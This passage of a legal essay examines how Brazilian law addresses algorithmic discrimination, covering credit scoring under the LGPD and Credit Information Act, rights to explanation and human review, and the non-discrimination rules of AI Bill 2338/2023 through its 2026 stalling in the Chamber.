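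Postcodes remain a problem. In the Brazilian credit experiment, the model's use of postcodes closely followed the racial composition of each area, but the model never identified anyone's race, so on an ordinary reading it did not "reveal" sensitive data. A court could decide that a strong enough correlation amounts to revealing, but it would have to choose how strong, because the LGPD provides no threshold.

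Article 21 most closely matches the fourth type. It forbids using data about a person's regular exercise of rights against that person, so it would have stopped the German credit bureaus from penalising people for checking their scores. Its wording is not limited to rights under the data protection statute, as the German rule was, so someone who had sued a former employer could plausibly invoke it against a recruiter who held the lawsuit against them. It does not cover young men paying more for health insurance, because a person's sex is not a record of exercising a right. Brazilian law therefore supports the narrower version of the fourth type.

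### The Credit Information Act and the credit-scoring ruling

Credit databases are subject to stricter rules. The Credit Information Act, in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 12.414, de 9 de junho de 2011* (2011), prohibits them from recording sensitive information, and this rule has no exception for people who consent. The Act also prohibits "excessive" information, which it defines as information unconnected with the analysis of credit risk.

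That definition limits the second prohibition, because a lender can argue that any trait that predicts default is connected with credit risk. The more accurate a proxy is, the less likely it is to count as excessive. The ban on sensitive information may offer more protection, because its list includes "social origin", which the LGPD's list omits. A lawyer could argue that a score based on living in a poor district uses information about social origin. This argument has some force if the lender uses the address only as a sign of poverty, and less if the lender has separate evidence that local conditions affect repayment.

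The main precedent is REsp 1.419.697, a 2014 ruling in which the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) held that credit scoring is lawful and does not require the consumer's consent. Under the STJ's *Súmula 550*, consumers who ask must receive an explanation of the data sources and personal information used in the score. If a company breaks the legal limits on scoring, the lender, the database operator, the data source and the business that consulted the score may all be strictly and jointly liable for moral (non-financial) damages.

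Under the ruling, a consumer must prove that a lender wrongly refused credit because of incorrect or outdated data, but for sensitive or excessive information the court's wording requires only that someone used it. This difference parallels the typology, in which using sensitive information wrongs the whole group and not just the people misclassified. The ruling does not list an accurate generalisation from permitted data as a violation, and the solvent applicant gains little from it beyond an explanation.

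Even the strong rule on sensitive data had little visible effect. Mattiuzzo found no case in which a person claimed that a credit bureau had used sensitive or excessive information. This is poor evidence that bureaus obeyed the law, because people are unlikely to sue over a score when they cannot see what went into it. A study by the Brazilian institute ITS Rio found that two of the main bureaus, Serasa and Boa Vista, offered little transparency about their data and no adequate channel for people to contact them.

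Later decisions by the court concern the disclosure of data, not discrimination, but they show how much the outcome depends on proof. The STJ (2024) presumed moral damage where a credit database had improperly made a person's registration data available to others. It held that the 2014 precedent applies only to scoring, not to running a database. The STJ (2025) left in place a refusal of damages because the claimant had shown neither that a company had disclosed the data nor that he had suffered harm. A person who suspects a discriminatory score faces a similar difficulty, because the company holds the evidence.

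The number of people affected has probably grown since Mattiuzzo wrote. Only about five million consumers out of a potential hundred million then had a positive credit file, which records the payments they make as well as their debts. Complementary Law 166 of April 2019 authorised database operators to open such files without asking consumers first. Mattiuzzo had expected the reform to remove the Act's liability clause, but the Banco Central do Brasil described the bill as adjusting that clause while keeping strict and joint liability. A wider database could help a solvent person in a poor district, because the lender could consider a record of paid bills as well as the address.

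### Transparency and audit

Mendes and Mattiuzzo consider several ways of uncovering discrimination that its victims cannot see. Pasquale and Citron want people to have access to all the data about them, and experts at the US Federal Trade Commission to inspect the datasets, source code and programmers' notes behind credit scores. Pasquale and Citron see little evidence that less secrecy would reduce innovation.

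Kroll and colleagues make four objections. Some secrets are legitimate, since tax evaders who knew exactly how the authorities detect fraud could avoid detection. Source code is often not enough to verify what a program does unless its designers planned for verification. Some programs use random numbers, so an observer who runs a lottery program again will get different winners. A system that learns may also have changed by the time anyone inspects it. They prefer what they call procedural regularity, which holds an institution to consistent rules without requiring it to publish everything.

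Edwards and Veale doubt that explanations help even when people get them. They fear that explanations will produce "meaningless transparency", as online privacy notices have already produced "meaningless consent". A person would learn why a computer rejected them but have no remedy. Edwards and Veale prefer better design from the start and public agencies with the power to supervise it.

Preferring transparent models can even mean choosing worse ones. The invented lender that refuses everyone in one district follows a rule anyone can understand, but turns away 800 reliable people. If it also used income and payment history, its model would be harder to explain, but it would refuse far fewer of them. Mattiuzzo cites a more general result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who found that simplifying a prediction rule can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. In their example, a college ignores all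 application essays to keep its ranking simple, which harms disadvantaged applicants who wrote excellent ones.

An audit can work even if the code is not published. Sunstein and colleagues, whom Mendes and Mattiuzzo also cite, argue that investigators can learn things by testing an algorithm that they could not learn by questioning a person. A manager may not know whether an applicant's address influenced a decision, but an investigator can change the address and run the model again, as the Brazilian researchers did when they changed applicants' location from São Paulo to Bahia.

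The LGPD provides a limited right to an explanation and an even more limited audit power. Under Article 20, a company that makes an automated decision must, on request, provide clear information about its criteria and procedures, but it may protect trade secrets. If it withholds the information on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discriminatory aspects. An audit therefore happens only if somebody asks for the information, the company refuses by citing trade secrets and the authority decides to act, which makes it badly suited to discrimination that nobody suspects. Mattiuzzo places more hope in the authority's separate power, under Articles 10 and 38, to demand impact reports from companies.

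Audits also need data that the law makes hard to collect. Bryce Goodman, discussing the European rules, warns that removing sensitive data can make discrimination impossible to detect. To compare how a model treats black and white applicants, an auditor must know or estimate who is black. The credit experiment had to rely on census figures for whole areas. Article 11 of the LGPD has an exception for research bodies, but none specifically for a lender that wants to test its own model. The lender would need consent or would have to argue that another exception applies, such as a legal obligation.

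Whoever carries out the audits needs some independence from the government, which uses algorithms too. Mattiuzzo wanted a specialised authority with its own budget, and criticised the executive order of December 2018 that placed the authority under the president's office. An executive order of September 2025, which Congress converted into law in February 2026, changed the authority's legal status and made it the National Data Protection Agency.

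### Review by someone who can change the decision

Mendes and Mattiuzzo argue that the people who review contested decisions must understand the algorithmic process and have the power to change the outcome. Ideally, they should also consider whether the system itself needs correction because the same mistake is likely to happen again.

A Polish programme shows why the power to change a decision is not enough. In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. The third profile was for people the system rated furthest from employment. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that 38% of labour offices ran none of the programmes meant for people in this profile. Officials could override the computer's choice of profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases.

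The right to review in Article 20 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Mattiuzzo asked whether the Polish decisions would qualify, since an official was formally involved in each. Under European guidance, a decision with only token human involvement still counts as solely automated, and a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. She considered the question open in Brazil. If a Brazilian court accepted a nominal human check, a company could avoid Article 20 by having an employee approve every score.

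When Congress first passed the LGPD, Article 20 gave people a right to review "by a natural person". The executive order of December 2018 deleted those words, and the final version, in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), left them out. Mendes and Mattiuzzo's article appeared five months later, so in insisting on human review they were already arguing for more than Brazilian law required.

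Silva and Silva, in *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas*, point out that the Act no longer specifies who should conduct the review. Sardinha sees a risk that unfair and discriminatory decisions will persist without a human reviewer, but accepts that requiring one could discourage digital businesses. Maranhão and a co-author argue that Brazil's rules on automated decisions differ in structure from the European Union's, partly because Brazil's are built around a right to review. The European rules start from a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions.

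How much it matters that Article 20 no longer requires a human reviewer depends on what went wrong. A computer can correct wrongly recorded payment dates and recalculate the score, but if the lender relied only on an address, the program will refuse the applicant every time it runs. That applicant needs a chance to submit payslips, and somebody has to decide whether they outweigh the score. A human reviewer who sees only the address and the score is no better placed than the program to decide, and may bring prejudices of their own. Article 20 would protect atypical applicants better if it again required human review and also required the reviewer to consider new evidence.

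## The non-discrimination rules of Brazil's AI bill

Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence, would close several gaps in the LGPD. Its original text defines indirect discrimination, covers systems that discriminate unintentionally, and restores a right to human review. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### The commission of jurists

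At the start of 2022 the Senate had three AI bills to consider, one of which the Chamber had already passed. According to The Brazilian Report, a news site, the Senate worried that this bill was moving too fast and was not robust enough. On 17 February the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who presents the report.

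The commission had eighteen members. Pacheco (2023) writes in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* that it heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written submissions and asked the Senate's legislative staff to study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. It delivered its final report and a draft law on 6 December 2022. The Senado Federal's record of the commission lists the publication at pages 4 to 915 of a supplement to the Senate's gazette. Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023 and wrote that it was based on the commission's conclusions.

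### The rules in the original bill

The bill defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference whose purpose or effect is to deny or restrict the equal enjoyment of rights because of personal characteristics. Its examples of such characteristics are geographical origin, race, colour or ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, age, disability, religion and political opinion. Because effects count as well as purposes, a lender could discriminate even if it only wanted to avoid defaults. This is much less clear under the LGPD, whose general rule refers to discriminatory "purposes".

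Discrimination is indirect if an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion can disadvantage members of a specific group, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate objective or justification.

Article 12 uses these definitions to bar anyone from deploying or using an AI system that could lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. The ban covers discrimination through sensitive data, disproportionate effects linked to characteristics such as race or class, and the worsening of a group's vulnerability, even through criteria that look neutral. Companies may still differentiate between people or groups if their reasons are "demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate" in light of the right to equality and other fundamental rights.

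Article 12 handles postcodes better than the typology does. A court considering a credit model like Vilarino and Vicente's would ask whether the postcode puts black applicants at a disadvantage and, if so, whether the lender can justify using it. The court would not have to decide whether the postcode reveals anyone's race. The lender could argue that the postcode makes the model more accurate. The bill does not specify how large a gain in accuracy would justify a given disadvantage, but the word "demonstrated" suggests that the lender has to produce the evidence.

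People could also contest individual decisions, recommendations and predictions that significantly affect them. Article 9 extends this right to decisions that rest on certain inferences:

- inferences from data that are inadequate or abusive for the purpose;
- inferences from imprecise or statistically unreliable methods;
- inferences that do not adequately consider a person's individuality and personal characteristics.

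If a lender judged a solvent applicant by address alone, the applicant could rely on the words about individuality without showing that the address was a proxy for race. Read literally, those words would cover nearly every score, and only "adequately" limits them. But Article 9 gives the applicant a right to contest the decision and does not ban the score, so a broad reading would do less harm here than it would in a prohibition.

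Article 10 adds a right to request human intervention or review. If a company proves that human review is impossible, it must find another effective way to reconsider the decision and must take the person's arguments into account. The right also covers partly automated decisions, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee approve every score. Under Article 8, a person can also ask for a free explanation of the main factors behind a decision. The company must provide it within fifteen days, or thirty if it extends the deadline.

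The bill places further duties on companies that supply or operate high-risk systems. The original list of these systems includes credit scoring, recruitment, access to essential services and the assessment of whether someone will commit a crime. The companies must keep logs that make discriminatory effects detectable, test the system's accuracy, and check the data for missing information about groups. They must also take corrective measures to keep structural social biases out of the system, and use an inclusive design team. An impact assessment must record tests for discriminatory effects, and its conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets. Unlike the LGPD's audit power, these checks would apply even if nobody suspected anything.

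The bill would also make it easier for victims to obtain compensation. The supplier or operator of a high-risk system would be liable for harm without proof of fault. For other systems, the court would presume fault unless the company disproved it. The authority could impose fines of up to 50 million reais per violation.

One provision bars public bodies that use biometric systems from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. This could make discrimination harder to find, because a police force needs those data to check whether its facial recognition misidentifies black people more often than white people.

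### What the Senate changed

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI to examine the jurists' report and the related bills, according to the report by Gomes, the committee's rapporteur. Senators proposed almost 200 amendments. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the committee approved the text after a deal between the party blocs, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024.

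The Senate kept the right to non-discrimination but reworded it. The original bill gave people a right to non-discrimination and to the correction of "direct, indirect, illegal or abusive" discriminatory biases. The later wording refers to "illicit or abusive" discrimination and to the correction of "illegal or abusive" biases, whether direct or indirect. Souza, Carvalho and Aquino quote it in *Direitos humanos e inteligência artificial*, a conference volume edited by Silva and Engelmann (2025).

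The change narrows the right on paper. Any indirect bias qualified in the original, but in the Senate's version it must also be illegal or abusive. The practical difference may be small, since the original already excused criteria with a legitimate justification. But the change could affect who has to prove what. A company that relies on the original exception has to demonstrate its reasons, while a person who alleges abuse under the Senate's version might have to show what made the practice abusive.

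Article 6, IX of the LGPD also uses the phrase "illicit or abusive," but applies it to the purpose of the discrimination, while the Senate applied it to the discrimination itself. The Senate's wording avoids the question of how a lender can have an abusive purpose without meaning to discriminate. The reworded right also expressly belongs to both individuals and groups, which suits cases where a system harms everyone who shares a trait.

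CGI.br, the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil, welcomed the Senate's decision to keep indirect discrimination in the text but objected to a change in the risk rules. The original bill required suppliers to assess the risk level of every AI system before putting it on the market. Under Article 12 of the Senate's version, a company "may" do so. CGI.br finds this contradictory because the company's duties depend on the level of risk. It proposes making the assessment compulsory again, with a simpler procedure for small firms and low-impact systems. A recruiter that never classifies its software may not realise that the stricter duties apply, and a rejected candidate is unlikely to discover the omission.

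### Did the 2019 article influence the bill?

Mendes was well placed to bring the article's ideas into the draft, but the commission had seventeen other members. One of them, Danilo Doneda, had helped prepare the LGPD, as Cueva said at the meeting where Mendes presented the report (Senado Federal transcript). Mattiuzzo was not a member. According to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), she was also not among the seventeen speakers invited to the hearing on 29 April 2022, though that list covers only about a quarter of the specialists the commission heard.

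Pacheco's justification for the bill cites no academic work. If the 900 pages published with the commission's report cite the article, that would show that the commission knew of it, but not that these rules came from it.

The justification cites the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in 2022, as a source for the definitions. Article 1 of the Convention defines racial discrimination as a distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in public or private life, whose purpose or effect is to nullify or curtail the equal enjoyment of rights. The bill repeats this almost word for word. It also adopts the Convention's definition of indirect discrimination, including the exception for a reasonable and legitimate objective or justification.

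The drafters made two main changes. They replaced the Convention's list of race, colour, lineage and national or ethnic origin with the bill's longer list of characteristics. They also replaced the Convention's standard for judging a justification, international human rights law, with the right to equality and other fundamental rights. Neither change suggests that they drew on the 2019 article in particular.

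The bill's other rules match the four types unevenly:

| Type in Mendes and Mattiuzzo | Closest rule in the original bill | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | Right to contest inferences from unreliable methods (Art. 9, §2, II) | Close |
| Generalisation | Right to contest inferences that neglect individuality (Art. 9, §2, III) | Close |
| Use of sensitive information | Ban on discrimination through sensitive data (Art. 12, I) | Partial |
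| Limitation of the exercise of rights | No specific rule | None |

Article 9 is the best evidence that Mendes and Mattiuzzo's work influenced the bill. It lets people contest both of the situations in their definition of algorithmic discrimination, and the Convention's definitions contain nothing like it. But the drafters could have found similar ideas in Germany's rules on credit scoring. The duty to use an inclusive design team also matches a recommendation in their paper, though the idea of diverse teams is too general to show where the drafters got it.

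Article 12's rule on sensitive data is broader than the corresponding type in the typology because it does not require an endogenous trait or a historically discriminated group. A lender that lowered Catholics' scores because of their religion would therefore discriminate under the bill, though perhaps not under the typology. An insurer that charges young men more for car insurance would need the bill's exception for legitimate differentiation, whereas the typology excludes car insurance from this type.

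The bill has no specific rule on feedback loops, which are central to the article's account of endogenous traits. Souza, Carvalho and Aquino point out that the European Union's AI Act requires measures against biased feedback loops. The closest Brazilian provision is the duty to keep high-risk systems from perpetuating and amplifying structural biases. The bill also has no specific rule against penalizing people for exercising a right, as the German bureaus did when they lowered people's scores for checking them, although the LGPD already prohibits such penalties.

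The Convention is therefore a documented source of the definitions. The 2019 article is a plausible but unproven source of Article 9.

### Objections and replies

At the hearing on 29 April 2022, industry representatives mostly accepted regulation but wanted it to depend on risk. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, of the technology manufacturers' association P&D Brasil, compared a driverless vehicle sowing seeds on a farm with one on a public road. He argued that heavy duties for low-risk uses would hold back Brazilian industry, and that liability should also vary with risk. The original bill partly took this approach by reserving strict liability for systems of high or excessive risk.

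Opposition to the bill as a whole was stronger by late 2024. Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta. It attributed the committee's failure to vote on an earlier version to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance from the right. This does not show that the companies objected to the non-discrimination rules in particular.

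Senator Esperidião Amin's amendments would have affected those rules more directly. Amin proposed that only people who suffer direct, significant and negative effects should count as "affected" by a system, arguing that including indirect effects would create legal uncertainty. He also wanted impact assessments to weigh a system's benefits. The narrower definition would make companies' obligations easier to predict, but it could exclude real victims. For example, if a credit bureau penalises people for checking their scores, someone who hears about the penalty and therefore never checks has suffered only an indirect effect.

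In his justification, Pacheco rejects the premise that protecting rights hinders economic growth, and says clear rules give companies legal certainty. This is more an aspiration than an argument, since testing for bias costs money. CGI.br gives a more specific reply: systems that are neither high-risk, generative nor general-purpose have few duties under the Senate's text, and other laws already require them not to discriminate. Pita, in *Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, made a similar case to the Chamber on the federal government's behalf, pointing to duties graded by risk and more flexible rules for small companies.

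Civil-society groups worried that the bill would offer too little protection. In its *Nota Técnica* on the bill, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), a coalition of digital-rights organisations, argued that AI needs transparency and diversity from the design stage. It warned that regulation would otherwise endorse structural discrimination and "racist and colonial perspectives". In May 2024 the coalition and several allied groups objected to police use of facial recognition and asked the Senate to restore part of the original list of high-risk systems. The consumer group Idec (2024) saw some relevant advances and a series of problems in the Senate committee's draft, and proposed deletions and additions.

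The campaigners got only part of what they wanted on facial recognition. The original bill allowed continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation. The Senate's version bans real-time use in public spaces but makes exceptions, including for criminal investigations and searches for missing people. Souza, Carvalho and Aquino report the criticism that these exceptions could perpetuate algorithmic racism. A general right to non-discrimination offers limited help here, because a person the police stop by mistake is harmed before they can contest the match.

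Machado and Ferreira Júnior criticize the legislative process. They searched the work of the Chamber's committee on human rights, minorities and racial equality from 2022 to 2024 for terms such as "algorithmic racism" and "automation of inequality", and found that the committee had engaged little with the subject. Their starting hypothesis is that Brazilian lawmaking rests on universalist premises that obscure race. One committee's limited engagement is consistent with that hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because the committee may have had other reasons.

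Their criticism applies only partly to the bill's text, which names race, colour and ethnicity and takes its definitions from a treaty against racism. But the drafters turned a definition of racial discrimination into a general one that lists race alongside age and political opinion. This gives more people a claim but makes the treaty's focus on racism less visible.

The digital rights research organisation Data Privacy Brasil supported the Senate's compromise, Gomes's final report, in its *Nota pública* of 3 December 2024. It saw the report as an attempt to balance innovation with fundamental rights, but regretted the loss of protections for workers and warned about pressure from powerful industries.

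### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's record. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. The Senate would have to consider any changes the deputies made. CGI.br has asked the Chamber to give people enough time to study Ribeiro's text between its publication and the final vote.

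Two weeks later, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who use AI. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), its provisions include audits to combat algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions. Committee approval does not make the bill law, but some of these protections could advance separately from the general AI bill.

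In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote on Bill 2338 would not take place until after that year's elections. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) shows that Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur in late August. The vote appears not to have taken place by early December 2026.
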